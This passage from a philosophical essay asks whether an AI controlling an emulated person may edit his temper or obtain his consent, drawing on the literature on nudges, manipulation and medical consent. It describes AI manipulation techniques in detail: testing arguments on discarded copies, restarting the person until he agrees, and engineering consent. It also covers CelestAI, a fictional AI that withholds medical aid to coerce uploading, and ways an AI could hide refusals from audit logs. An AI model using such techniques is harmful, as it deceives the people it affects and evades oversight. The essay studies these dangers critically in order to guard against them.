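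He ends with three uncomfortable options. The spray's effect on the mind may be no more objectionable than the paint's, in which case the main objection to the spray is about the body. The paint may also be seriously objectionable. Or the two may differ morally for a reason nobody can explain. The first option would be alarming for Tomas, because his emulated brain has no biological tissue for the AI to invade. An edit that calmed him would then be no worse than the green paint.

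### From nudges to brain interventions

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the term "nudge" for an arrangement of choices that steers people without forcing them, often by triggering a mental shortcut. In the standard example, a cafeteria puts salad at eye level because people tend to take what they notice. Critics object that nudging fails to treat people as rational agents. Levy and the philosopher Andreas Schmidt have defended nudges against this objection. Douglas argues that their defences also apply to some brain interventions carried out without consent.

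Schmidt's defence depends on his view that a way of deciding is rational if it reliably helps a person with a given psychology achieve their ends in a given kind of environment. Taking the most noticeable food can pass this test even though it involves no deliberation, so a nudge doesn't have to exploit irrationality. It can even make people more rational. Most diners want to stay healthy, and the new layout makes taking the most noticeable food serve that end better.

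Douglas responds with the example of a cold prison cafeteria where the prisoners drink too little. The staff spray the air with a hormone that the body produces when it needs water. They announce this and the prisoners can see the spray, but the prisoners have nowhere else to eat. Thirst usually serves people's ends, so by Schmidt's standard the hormone exploits nothing irrational. Drinking more is good for the prisoners, so their responses now serve their ends better than before. Schmidt's defence covers the hormone as well as the salad, yet spraying the prisoners hardly seems like treating them as rational agents.

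Schmidt could reply that the hormone gives the prisoners no reason to drink, but it isn't obvious that a salad at eye level gives diners a reason to eat it. Levy thinks it does, because people take prominence as an implicit recommendation and following recommendations is often rational. Douglas answers that nobody can recognise a recommendation without being sensitive to whether someone is making one. A person who treats every dropped receipt as advice to visit the shop isn't recognising recommendations, even if someone once dropped one for that purpose. Diners seem to respond to the food's prominence rather than the motive for placing it there. In one experiment, a food nudge worked equally well whether or not the researchers disclosed its purpose.

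Levy could still make a weaker claim, which Douglas constructs for him. Perhaps a nudge gives a person a reason if it expresses the thought that they have one, and if their response depends partly on whether they really do. The hormone could also give reasons in this sense. The staff spray it because they think the prisoners ought to drink, and it might work best on those who most need water.

An AI could design an edit that weakens Tomas's anger at trivial slights, where hitting someone would wreck his own plans, but leaves his anger at real mistreatment alone. His temper would then follow his reasons better than before. If Schmidt and Levy are right about nudges, the AI could claim to have treated him as a rational agent even though it never asked for his consent.

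Douglas's argument is conditional, so it can support opposite conclusions. Someone who is sure that nudges respect people can infer that some edits do too, and so permit more editing. If they are instead sure that the hormone does not respect people, they can infer that the defences of nudging are too permissive, and so object to more nudging. For a controller, the stricter conclusion is more plausible. People probably tolerate cafeteria nudges because the nudges are weak and there are other places to eat, and neither limit need apply to what an AI does in a world it runs. The stricter conclusion also fits the right against mental interference that Douglas defends, which covers loot boxes as well as brain stimulation.

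The philosopher Ivanković defends the ordinary view that nudges and brain interventions differ morally. He considers three possible grounds: physical invasiveness, whether people can learn of the influence and avoid it, and whether some such influence is inevitable. He concedes that each may be insufficient alone but argues that together they distinguish nudges from brain interventions. His argument may well work for living people, but Tomas has no physical brain to invade and cannot leave his world. The first two grounds therefore do little to separate nudging him from editing him, which leaves only inevitability.

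### A world with no neutral setting

Defenders of nudging often argue that a nudge only substitutes one influence for another, since a cafeteria, for example, has to put some food at eye level. Douglas, in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, sets out the argument in two premises. The first is that all the nudge's influences are of a kind that would have been present anyway. The second is that an intervention wrongs nobody if all its influences are of that kind. Together they imply that the nudge wrongs nobody.

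Douglas then imagines a cafeteria that sprays a drug to give customers a mild desire for the flavours found in vegetables. Hormones and blood sugar already affect people's appetites, so the spray replaces one chemical influence with another. Unlike the old influence, the new one is deliberate, and it favours different food, but the same is usually true of moving the salad. Anyone who excuses moving the salad despite these differences needs another reason to condemn the spray. Douglas thinks the most promising reason is a right over one's body. But that right probably derives from a deeper right over one's person, which a deliberate nudge might also infringe.

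If Tomas is an emulated person, some set of parameters always determines how angry he gets, so an AI that edited his temper could defend the edit by saying that it had only replaced one set with another. The same defence would excuse almost any change to his mind.

The mistake is in the second premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a man on a crowded subway train who is bound to bump into other passengers. He notices a rival for a job and deliberately bumps him out of the door as it closes, to make him late for his interview. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. Likewise, the AI isn't entitled to choose the influence that serves its purpose just because something was always going to influence Tomas.

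The AI's position is harder than the passenger's in one respect, because the passenger can try to stand still. The AI has to choose the light in Tomas's room, its own tone of voice and how often anyone insults him. Copying his old flat or arranging the room at random would also be a choice. The AI might also be able to predict how each arrangement would affect his temper, in which case it could not claim that the effect was an accident.

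The AI can still avoid choosing an arrangement for the sake of that effect. If it paints the walls green because Tomas likes green, and foresees that this will calm him, it resembles a passenger who knows he will jostle people. If it paints them green to calm him and doesn't tell him, it is closer to the man who pushed his rival off the train. But outsiders would find it hard to check the AI's motive, and a clever AI could give an innocent reason for any colour. It would be safer to start Tomas in surroundings close to those he left, tell him which features the AI chose and why, and let him change them. The starting arrangement would still influence him, but he would have some control over how long it lasted.

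### Arguments tested on copies

Conversation alone can change people's views considerably. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, ran three experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults, in which 19 language models argued for positions on political issues. They measured agreement on a 100-point scale and compared people whom a model had tried to persuade with a control group. They estimated that the most persuasive set-up would shift views by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. Training models to persuade and prompting them to fill their replies with information both increased the effect, but the models also became less accurate. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one point on average.

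These were short conversations about politics that participants could leave, so the figures don't apply to a man's feelings about his own temper. The small effect of tailoring is mildly reassuring about an AI that knows only a few facts about someone, but a controller could learn far more.

*Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation* (Faraoni, 2023) describes systems that track how each user reacts and keep adjusting what they show. The legal scholar Karen Yeung named this technique hypernudging, and Susser compares it to a cafeteria that rearranges itself for every person who walks in. But a website's operators have to experiment on the same person they want to influence, and that person may remember the earlier attempts and become suspicious.

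A controller could instead start a thousand copies of Tomas from the same saved state, try a different argument on each, and then use the most successful argument on the Tomas who will go on living. He would hear only that argument, and it would seem remarkably good. The AI would not need to know why it worked. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people outside the computer might never see that anyone had copied or manipulated a digital mind.

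This method also removes almost all the evidence that Tomas's agreement would normally provide. Suppose an argument has a 10% chance of convincing him if its conclusion is true and a 1% chance if it is false (both numbers are invented). If the AI tries one argument and he agrees, his agreement is good evidence, because it is ten times as likely if the conclusion is true. If the AI instead tries 500 arguments on copies of him, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^500, or almost 100%, if the conclusion is true, and 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%, if it is false. The AI can therefore convince him almost regardless of the truth. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but real arguments would overlap, so the AI might need many more copies.

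A rule against lying would not solve this problem. The AI could tell Tomas true stories about men whose tempers ruined them, in whatever order had shaken the copies most, just after reminding him of the night he put a man in hospital, and leave out the times his temper had protected him. On Noggle's version of the trickery account, this would still be manipulation if it made Tomas dwell on some facts far more than they deserved. Claudia Mills argues more generally that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers". The AI would have chosen these truths because they moved him, and would have chosen falsehoods if those had worked better and the rules had allowed them.

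On Michael Klenk's account of manipulation, an AI can manipulate people without meaning to mislead them. He thinks a manipulator is someone who influences people without caring whether the method reveals reasons to them. A controller that keeps whatever wins agreement fits that description, even if its aims are kind. The account also applies to an algorithm the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, which tests variations of a website and keeps whatever increases sales, though it may have no intentions at all.

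Good teachers also try one explanation after another until something works, but this isn't manipulation, because they are trying to help students understand the explanation, including what is wrong with it. Robert Sparrow, whom Douglas quotes, adds that an educator must be open to the student changing the educator's mind. An AI could rehearse in that spirit by keeping the version that Tomas's copies could best explain and criticise, whether or not they agreed with it. That would not be manipulation, though the AI would still have created and discarded people to prepare for a conversation.

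### Questions that separate persuasion from manipulation

In *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, Kiener and Douglas apply three tests for nudges to brain implants: whether the influence is transparent, whether it preserves the person's rationality and whether the person can resist it. Their cases show that none of the tests is absolute. Maya, who has epilepsy, chooses not to hear about each seizure that her implant prevents, because the warnings frighten her. Robert's implant steadies his moods but also dulls his worry about a stressful job far from his friends, and he accepts the job without feeling the risks. A soothing room could similarly dull Tomas's anger, which sometimes helps him notice that someone is taking advantage of him.

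The tests therefore work better as questions than as strict rules, and the controller's powers call for some additional ones:

- Would the influence still work if the AI told Tomas what it was doing and why? If not, it depends on his ignorance. A "yes" is not enough to clear the AI, because some nudges work just as well after disclosure.
- Would the AI have said the same thing if his temper had been justified? If so, what it said does not depend on whether he has a reason to change.
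- How did the AI choose this argument or this room? Choosing the clearest version is teaching, but choosing whichever version made the most copies give in is manipulation.
- What did the AI leave out, and can Tomas hear it from someone the AI does not control?
- Can he end the conversation or change his surroundings without losing anything he needs?
- Could he change the AI's mind? If nothing he said could make any difference, the AI is not really reasoning with him.
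- What will the AI do if he says no? If it restarts him from a saved state and tries again, he will eventually say yes, and he won't remember having refused.

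## Asking a running person for consent

The AI could run Tomas, tell him honestly what it wants to change and ask for his consent. If his consent were valid, the edit would not infringe his right over his own mind. Tomas half regretted his temper, so he might well agree. But the AI controls almost everything that determines whether his consent would be valid.

### How doctors test consent

Valid consent is agreement by a competent person who understands the change and is free to refuse it. Doctors have long experience checking these conditions.

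Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, an adult is competent to make a decision if they can understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate their decision. Someone can fail this test for one decision and pass it for another, or fail it at night and pass it in the morning. Many American doctors use a similar list from psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and psychologist Thomas Grisso, which also requires patients to appreciate that the information applies to them. A woman who can recite the dangers of gangrene but insists that her blackened feet are only dirty understands the information without appreciating it. Neither test requires a sensible choice, and the Act bars doctors from treating people as incompetent merely because their decisions seem unwise.

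The UK Supreme Court ruled in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) that doctors must tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant, and about the reasonable alternatives. Many doctors also ask patients to explain the plan in their own words, because people often agree to things they haven't understood.

Doctors have no comparable checklist for judging whether a patient is free to refuse. They look for threats, pressure from relatives, and signs that the patient thinks further care depends on agreeing. Often the best they can do is talk to the patient alone.

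In 1973, a Michigan court decided a case rather like Tomas's, *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health*. A man whom the state had confined for some 17 years had signed a form agreeing to experimental brain surgery, which his doctors hoped would control his aggression. The court held that someone confined against his will could not validly consent to that operation, because his release might depend on cooperating with the people who were asking, and long confinement tends to weaken a person's ability to decide independently. The court left open whether such patients could consent to a safer, established procedure, but its ruling suggests that an institution should not get the benefit of the doubt when it seeks consent to a risky change to a man's temperament.

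### When the person asking controls everything

Tomas would probably pass the competence test, because a man with a quick temper can still understand and weigh a proposal when he is calm. The rule about unwise decisions is meant to stop anyone, including the AI, from treating a refusal as proof that anger had clouded his judgement.

A bigger problem is that doctors judge competence at a particular moment, and the AI can choose the moment. It could ask Tomas on the morning after an outburst, when he is most ashamed of himself. If he had no recent outburst, it could restore him to a state saved soon after one. He would be competent that morning, but his answer would tell us little about what he usually wants.

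Tomas also needs information that no hospital patient needs. He should know that he is an emulation, who controls him, which of his parameters the AI had to guess, and whether anyone has asked him this question before. A patient who doubts a surgeon can get a second opinion or phone a sister, but everything Tomas reads or hears comes through the AI, unless the AI lets someone else talk to him.

The AI also decides whether Tomas runs at all. This doesn't by itself make his consent worthless, because a patient on a ventilator depends on the hospital to breathe and can still refuse an operation. But the staff are not allowed to switch off the ventilator in response, the patient knows this, and other people would notice if they did. Tomas could be similarly free to refuse if he would lose nothing by refusing and had good reason to believe so. The AI's own promise is a poor reason, because an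 AI that can edit him could also edit his memory of the promise.

A running person can therefore give valid consent in principle, but examining that person cannot establish that the consent is valid. The medical tests mostly examine the patient, whereas in Tomas's case someone would have to examine the AI.

### Emma and four obstacles to her consent

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a hypothetical controller that passes none of these checks. In 2080, the company OpenMind builds an emulation named Emma by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Unlike Tomas, she has no earlier life as one particular person. Her mind is barely coherent at first, and she can think clearly only after the equivalent of several million years of processing.

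OpenMind then tries to make her safe and useful. Its engineers place her in staged situations that set her values against the interests of humanity, and sometimes let her believe she has escaped into the real world. When she makes a choice they dislike, they erase her memory of it, adjust her parameters and test her again. They regularly erase her memory even when she behaves well, so that she cannot plan against them. They attach stress and fear to unwanted thoughts until she stops having them. By the end, she holds the company's values deeply, and they feel authentic to her. The engineers also give her an aversion to reflecting on those values. One stage lasts about ten million years for Emma and just under two years for the company.

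OpenMind looks for the mood that suits each task. Emma does paperwork best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a pleasant holiday, so the engineers put her in that state. An AI could use the same technique to find the state in which Tomas is most likely to agree.

Bradley and Saad use Emma's case to illustrate ten wrongs that developers could easily commit, not to predict how a typical emulation will be treated. They also consider whether OpenMind could avoid wronging her by getting her consent, and they find four obstacles. These obstacles apply to Tomas's case to different degrees.

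OpenMind cannot ask Emma before it starts shaping her, because there is no coherent person to ask yet. By the time she can answer, the shaping has already affected what she will say. Tomas has less of this problem because he formed his views over a lifetime before any AI could alter them. But if the AI made him a little more agreeable when it filled the gaps in his scan, it would have made him more likely to say yes before asking him. An outsider should check how the AI filled those gaps before it raises the subject of his temper.

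Emma also can't give informed consent, because the tests work only if she doesn't know they are tests. She might agree in general to being deceived, as volunteers in psychology experiments sometimes do. But those volunteers can leave, and the researchers tell them the truth afterwards, whereas OpenMind erases Emma's memory. An AI that only wants to spare Tomas regret has no need to deceive him. If it also wants proof that the edited Tomas would be safe around other people, it has the same reason as OpenMind to stage insults and see how he reacts, and it should tell him in advance that it will.

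Even if OpenMind could inform Emma fully, Bradley and Saad find something morally dubious about engineering someone's agreement to treatment that would ordinarily harm them and that mainly benefits others. They think this raises the standard of evidence for consent, just as doctors want much stronger proof of consent from someone donating a kidney to a stranger than from a patient having a routine procedure for their own benefit. How much evidence the temper edit requires depends on who gains from it. A calmer temper might save Tomas a lot of regret, but it would also make him easier for the AI to manage. When the asker benefits from a yes, the proof required should be closer to what doctors want from a kidney donor.

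Finally, Emma changes so much that her consent at one point doesn't show that she still consents later. Surgical patients can withdraw, but they usually have the same values throughout the operation. If the AI weakened Tomas's temper in ten stages and asked before each one, every stage might make him more compliant and so more likely to agree to the next, and his tenth yes would mostly be a result of the earlier edits. Tomas could guard against this by deciding the full extent of the edit before it begins. The partly edited Tomas could then stop the process early but could not agree to extend it.

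### Agreement that the controller has produced

Bostrom and Shulman propose that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should use it for work without that consent. They add that informed consent is "not reliably sufficient" to protect AIs, even those as capable as a human adult. Both propositions are tentative and concern AIs in general, but the reasons for them apply at least as well to emulated people.

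Bostrom and Shulman's main worry is engineered consent, which is agreement that the controller has produced by shaping the person or by selecting among copies. Emma's case is an example of shaping. Selection can produce the same result without altering anyone's mind. Suppose an employer asks 1,000 emulated people to work without pay, and 999 refuse. The employer then makes 999,000 copies of the one who agreed. Now 99.9% of a population of one million consents, although only one of the original thousand did. Each person's consent may be sincere and informed. Bostrom and Shulman fear that market demand for such compliance would create an enormous exploited underclass.

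They also suggest not creating any mind likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of having been created. Otherwise a designer could excuse the misery by designing the mind to approve.

Legal rights may not help much. In a podcast interview quoted by Effective Altruism Forum contributor rgb, Shulman imagines an AI that owns itself, earns money and can vote. If its makers designed it to send them every dollar and vote as they prefer, he says, its rights are "just empty shells". Those rights may even do harm by giving the makers more votes and more money to reshape society.

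Consent is normally evidence that a change suits the person, who usually knows their own interests better than a stranger does. Requiring it also leaves the decision to that person, so a competent patient may accept or refuse an operation even when the doctor knows better. When an AI engineers consent, the agreement is no better evidence than agreement obtained by testing arguments on copies, and the AI had already made the decision when it chose what the person would say.

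### Willing servants and Sun Probe

Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, doubts that a desire counts for less because somebody designed it. He defends building robots that are people in every moral sense but that want, from the moment they exist, to do our laundry. Unlike slaves, these robots would not work against their will. Humans didn't choose to enjoy food either, and nobody thinks it cruel to throw a stick for a retriever, even though breeders selected retrievers to love fetching. If the robot can set its own goals, letting it wash clothes respects them, and if it can't, the work wrongs it no more than it would wrong a washing machine.

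Petersen's *Designing People to Serve* develops the argument with an imagined machine, the Person-o-Matic, which makes a person to almost any specification at the push of a button. If evolution someday produced humans who loved helping others above everything else, they would seem as free as we are. The machine could build an exact duplicate of one of them, and it would be odd if the duplicate were less free only because someone had designed it. A person designed to love doing laundry also couldn't complain that the designer should have given them nobler desires, since pressing a different button would have created somebody else.

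Petersen adds that if the servants reasoned their way out of wanting to serve, it would be wrong to make them continue. He admits that he sometimes can't shake the feeling that there is something "ethically fishy" about his conclusion, though he gives the feeling little weight.

Petersen's defence would not permit the AI to rewrite Tomas against his will. Petersen explicitly excludes giving an existing person servile desires they would have opposed, which he considers "uncontroversially wrong". But a controller could defend consent that it had itself produced by borrowing his premise that the source of a desire doesn't matter.

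In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) test that premise with the character Sun Probe, a conscious, intelligent spacecraft whose first thought is to plunge into the Sun on a three-day scientific mission. Its makers gave it values that put the mission first, and it will feel ecstatic as it dissolves. It knows they designed it this way, and it is glad. It believes it has freely chosen to die for what it values most.

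Schwitzgebel and Garza find this the hardest of their cases, because the mission is worthwhile and a human scientist might also choose to die for it. They compare the first probe with Second Probe, who grows up with robot parents, goes to school, considers other ways of living and eventually becomes a solar scientist. By launch day it differs from the first probe only in its memories, and both go through the same reasoning on the way down. Yet Second Probe's choice seems more fully its own, because it had a real chance to end up wanting something else. They conclude that any AI with a human-like capacity to reflect on its values should have time to explore and perhaps change them. For the same reason, they doubt that the cow in a Douglas Adams novel that cheerfully invites diners to eat it can really consent.

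In the interview that rgb quotes, Shulman suspects this view is too parochial. Humans cling to life and status for evolutionary reasons, and a mind with a recent backup might reasonably care less about losing one body. But he does not think consent settles the matter either. He imagines an AI that keeps seeking out painful experiences because the part of its mind that is in charge is committed to them, while other parts strongly object.

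The effect on consent is clearer when a mind is changed partway through life than when it is designed from scratch. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) borrows an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a hard-working graduate student, and Beth is a more relaxed one. Their dean hypnotises Beth until she has Ann's attitude to work. Although the two now think alike, only Ann seems to govern herself. If both then agreed to take on extra research for the dean, he could rely on Ann's agreement but hardly on Beth's.

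Petersen could fairly answer that nobody chooses their upbringing, so Second Probe's values also came from outside. But parents don't usually raise a child to give one particular answer and then treat that answer as permission. Engineered consent is objectionable because someone produces the answer and then relies on it, so the dean cannot cite the agreement he produced in Beth as permission. This objection doesn't imply that every designed desire is suspect.

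History may not be the only thing to check. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, sets it aside and asks whether the person who agrees has enough self-respect. He describes a sixty-year-old man who has cleaned his university's cafeteria since the 1980s and has never wanted a grander job. The man follows reasonable orders, but he took the job because it suits him. A servant who thinks its own interests barely count lacks that self-respect, however happy it is. Tomas could agree to the edit with his self-respect intact if he was tired of apologising to people he loved. If he agreed because he thought the AI's convenience mattered more than his character, that would be a reason to stop and find out where he got the idea.

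### Asking again after erasing the refusal

An AI can also engineer Tomas's consent by restarting him from the same saved state until he agrees, without changing his values or improving its arguments. Suppose his answer varies with his mood, and he agrees to the temper edit one time in ten. Each time he refuses, the AI restores him to a state saved just before the question and asks again. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one yes in n runs is 1 − 0.9^n, which is 52% after 7 runs, 90% after 22 and 99% after 44. If each conversation lasted an hour and the AI ran him at a thousand times normal speed, all 44 would take less than three minutes.

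The runs might not be independent. A deterministic program restarted from the same state with the same inputs gives the same answer, so the AI would have to vary something, such as the time of day, the wording or random noise in the simulation. If Tomas had a settled view, and the one-in-ten figure only reflected our uncertainty about what it was, asking 44 times would leave the chance of a yes at 10%. Asking repeatedly raises the chance if he wavers, as a man who half regrets his temper probably does.

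There is nothing wrong with asking more than once. Doctors go back to patients who have refused treatment, and some patients change their minds. But those patients remember refusing and can object to being asked again. Tomas can do neither if the AI has erased the earlier conversation. Each erasure also alters his memory without his consent. If he eventually says yes, he has not changed his mind, because he did not remember refusing when he accepted. Under this procedure a refusal never ends the matter, so he is not free to refuse, even though nobody threatens him.

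A recording of the final conversation would show only a full explanation and a willing yes, and Tomas would sincerely insist nobody had asked him before. An inspector would need a log of every time the AI started, paused, copied, restored or edited him, with the exact question and answer from every run, including the discarded ones. Each entry could contain a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so that deleting a refusal later would leave a fingerprint that didn't match.

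The AI might leave the refusals out of the log, so someone else should measure how much computing time it spends running Tomas and compare that with what he remembers. If the hardware ran him for 44 hours and he remembers one, the AI should have to explain the other 43. This check would still miss an AI that could predict his answers without running him, because there would be no extra hours. An inspector would then have to ask why the AI asked him when it did and in those words, and the answer would be much harder to verify.

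It would help to treat Tomas's first informed refusal as final unless he remembers it and reopens the question himself. Patients don't need such a strict rule, because they remember how many times the doctor has asked.

### A rule that demands only a yes

In *Friendship is Optimal*, a 2012 online novella by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, a games company builds an AI called CelestAI to run a My Little Pony game and satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". CelestAI concludes that it can do this best by scanning people's brains and running them inside the game. Its maker has forbidden it to upload anyone without their consent, and it obeys this rule to the letter while working to get everyone to agree.

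CelestAI may tell the company's employees only what it believes to be true, so it chooses which truths to tell and when. It also maintains that putting people in situations where their own choices make uploading more likely isn't coercion. According to the fan encyclopedia TV Tropes, it gains enough influence over the world to arrange events so that almost anyone would agree, even the reluctant, as it does with a man named Lars. TV Tropes' *Fridge / Friendship is Optimal*, a page of readers' afterthoughts, describes how CelestAI withholds medical aid from another man and lets him die while still trying to persuade him to upload.

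The rule does keep CelestAI from scanning that man, but it does nothing about the consequence of refusing, which for him is death. It also doesn't restrict what CelestAI does to people before it asks them. TV Tropes reports that some readers had to be told the story was horror rather than wish-fulfilment. Their mistake is understandable, since by the end the uploaded people have all said yes and seem content.

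CelestAI has to rearrange the outside world to get its answers. Tomas already lives in a world an AI arranges, so a rule that required only his spoken agreement would protect him even less. A better rule would require the AI to show that it had not changed him or his circumstances to get the answer, that he could talk to someone it doesn't control, and that he would go on running on the same terms if he refused. This would sometimes delay or prevent an edit he really wanted. But if the AI cannot meet these conditions, it should treat him as not having consented, and any case for the edit would need a different justification.

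## Deciding for a stored person who cannot be asked

While Tomas is stored, he can't consent or refuse. Doctors have a similar problem with unconscious patients, and one of their rules is to make the decision the patient would make if "miraculously lucid for an interval". *Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients*, by the law professor Rebecca Dresser (2004), quotes that phrase from a 1976 American court ruling. A family at a bedside can only imagine the lucid interval, but an AI that holds a runnable file can usually bring it about by starting Tomas, telling him where he is and asking him.

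### Waking the person to ask

Doctors often can't wait for a patient's answer, because someone with a burst appendix may die before waking up. A stored person doesn't get sicker and doesn't experience the wait. If the AI needed fifty years to learn how to run Tomas safely, he would go straight from his last memory to waking up. The delay would still matter, since his family would live through those fifty years and storage can fail. But the AI could protect him from a failing disk by making a backup, and weakening his temper wouldn't help with that. The Mental Capacity Act requires anyone deciding for an adult who lacks capacity to consider whether that person is likely to regain it, and when, and Tomas would probably regain his as soon as someone ran him.

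Sometimes nobody can wake the person and ask them. The AI might hold the data before anyone has written software that can emulate the person, or the scan might have lost so much that the emulation would be too delirious to follow a question.

Waking Tomas could also hurt him, because a fault in the circuits for pain or fear could start him in agony. IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay from a think tank on emerging technologies, proposes waking copied minds in stages. A review committee would first approve a short run of a small part of the mind, then allow longer and fuller runs if the earlier ones caused no pain or fear. Operators would put the mind into a "sleep-mode" if their instruments showed serious trouble. This would limit the suffering, but a partial Tomas might be able to suffer long before he could understand what the AI was asking. The AI should use such runs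 only to find out whether waking him is safe, and shouldn't count anything he says during them as consent.

The AI also has to decide what happens after the conversation. If it wakes Tomas for an hour and then goes back to the earlier file, it erases everything he lived through in that hour, so it should save his final state. He might ask to go on running, and a controller that would refuse him should think hard before waking him at all. Some people will leave instructions about waking, such as not to start them until their spouse can join them, and the AI should normally respect those.

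Tomas's temper isn't a good reason to leave him in storage, since he could be woken alone in a virtual room, where he can't hit anyone. An outsider should check any claim that waking him is impossible or cruel, because an AI that expects him to refuse the edit has a reason not to ask him.

### Instructions, proxies and best interests

When a patient can't decide, three legal standards usually apply in a fixed order, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*. Doctors follow the patient's earlier instructions if there are any. Otherwise, a proxy tries to work out what the patient would have decided. If there is too little evidence for that, the proxy chooses what is best for the patient.

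An earlier instruction, or advance directive, records the patient's own decision. But people write directives without knowing what they will face. Dresser notes that most directives only name a proxy, and that those with instructions are usually too general to help much. Someone who signs a preservation contract knows even less than a hospital patient, because nobody has ever been revived, so there is no former patient to ask.

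A proxy without instructions looks at the patient's past choices, beliefs and habits. Tomas's sister could point to his apologies for his temper or his reasons for keeping it. Relatives can easily find what they hope to find in such evidence. Dresser's *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients* describes a 78-year-old man named Spring, who was senile but conscious and needed dialysis to live. In 1980 a Massachusetts court let his family stop the dialysis because his wife and son said he would have wanted that. The court had no clear evidence of his earlier wishes. He had accepted the treatment while apparently competent, and according to press reports he had told his nurses that he wanted to live.

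An AI would have much better evidence than Spring's family had, because it would hold Tomas's whole mind on file. It might predict his answer very accurately. But the obvious way to predict it is to run him and ask, which would wake him and remove the need for a proxy. An AI that predicted his answer without running him would still have a conflict of interest if a calmer Tomas were easier for it to manage.

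A controller might go further and argue that Tomas has in effect agreed, because he would have agreed if asked. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, and the usual objection is that it isn't consent. If your neighbour would have lent you his ladder, he still hasn't lent it, and you can't take it from his garage when he is at home and you could ask him. If the house is on fire and he is away, his likely answer may excuse you, but the fire is the main justification, and his likely answer only shows that you aren't overriding him.

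The philosopher Ronald Dworkin makes a similar point about patients in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986). He thinks a guess about what someone would have preferred can help us judge what is good for them. But he doesn't think acting on that guess respects their autonomy, because autonomy lets people construct their own lives, and here other people would be constructing a life that they think fits. Tomas's answer would also vary with his mood, so the guess would largely depend on which mood the person making it imagines him in.

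Under the best-interests standard, the proxy openly makes the decision for the patient, weighing benefits such as pleasure and recovery against burdens such as pain, often by asking what a reasonable person would want. Dresser reports the common worry that healthy people will undervalue the lives of ill people. A controller could similarly undervalue life with a bad temper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the standard doesn't have to be so generic, because much of what is good for a person depends on what that person values. A proxy for Tomas would then have to take into account his belief that the temper protected him.

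This standard supports very little editing of someone who isn't running. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whom Dresser cites, argued that a permanently comatose patient can have only one interest, regaining their mental capacities. A stored person might have other interests, such as what happens to their family, but they can't enjoy a calmer temper while in storage. They benefit most if the controller keeps the file safe and intact until someone can run it.

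### Whether an earlier self can bind a later one

Suppose Tomas had left clear instructions. Dworkin and Dresser, both writing about dementia, disagreed about how far such instructions bind someone who has since changed.

Dworkin argues that we let people make decisions that are bad for them because autonomy protects their ability to shape a whole life around their own values. The reason can't only be that people know their own interests best, because we also let people smoke when they think they should quit. Someone who has the ability to shape their life may want to control what happens after they lose it, and Dworkin thinks their earlier decisions keep their authority. He calls this precedent autonomy.

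Dworkin illustrates this with a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later asks for one. If the man pleads for blood while he is competent, Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him, because he has made a new decision. But if an accident has deranged him, giving him the blood he demands would violate his autonomy, because he can no longer revoke his earlier decision. Dworkin accepts that respecting a demented patient's autonomy could mean letting them die while they plead to live, though he allows that we might have other reasons to save them.

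Dresser thinks this gives the earlier self too much power. Illness changes what people care about. Competent people can revise their decisions as they change, but incompetent patients can't. She also draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that we are connected to our past and future selves to varying degrees, through shared memories, beliefs and intentions. In his example, a young Russian socialist who will inherit land signs a document giving it to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he later asks, because he would then be a corrupted later self. Parfit thinks she could plausibly believe that her older husband can't release her from the promise. Dresser asks why she should be bound to a man who no longer exists when her present husband would lose so much.

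Dworkin later discussed Margo, a real woman with dementia. She read her mystery novel in a seemingly random order and couldn't remember names, but a medical student who visited her called her one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin imagined that she had once signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment. He thought it should bind, because people have "critical" interests in how their lives go as a whole as well as interests in pleasant experiences. *Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser, 1995) answers that we should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy their lives and take part in them. Agnieszka Jaworska takes a position between them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). She thinks a patient's present interests should prevail as long as the patient still values things, even if they need help acting on those values.

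Tomas is an easier case than Margo because storage doesn't change anyone. If he signed the form a month before he died, the man the AI wakes has changed about as much since signing as most people do in a month. If he signed it forty years before he died, he may have changed a great deal, but he was competent throughout and could have revised it. Once he is awake and competent, Dworkin and Dresser agree that his present decision replaces the form.

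The dispute would matter if damage left him permanently confused. Suppose he had written that he would rather be deleted than live like that, and the AI woke him and found him confused but cheerful. Dworkin would lean towards following the instruction and Dresser towards letting him live. I find Dresser more persuasive here, partly because deletion is final. Another reason is that the AI, unlike Margo's doctors, could pause him, if he didn't mind, and wait for a better way to repair him.

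A confused Tomas also couldn't replace his old instructions with new ones. *New VSED Advance Directive*, an article about instructions to withhold food and drink in late dementia, argues that a patient who reaches for food has not revoked such an instruction. The patient would have to understand the instruction and know they were revoking it. By the same standard, if the AI asked a confused Tomas whether he wanted to feel calmer and he nodded, he would not have consented to the edit.

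Either view would be dangerous if a controller could choose how much the person changed. A controller relying on Dresser's argument could edit Tomas heavily and then say that the man who had refused no longer existed. One relying on Dworkin's could keep him confused so that he never cancelled an old permission. The controller shouldn't be able to cancel an instruction, or keep one in force, by changing the person who gave it. *Research Advance Directives* offers some support for this, arguing that a directive's authority doesn't depend on the writer and the patient being strictly the same person.

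### What people with bipolar disorder say about binding themselves

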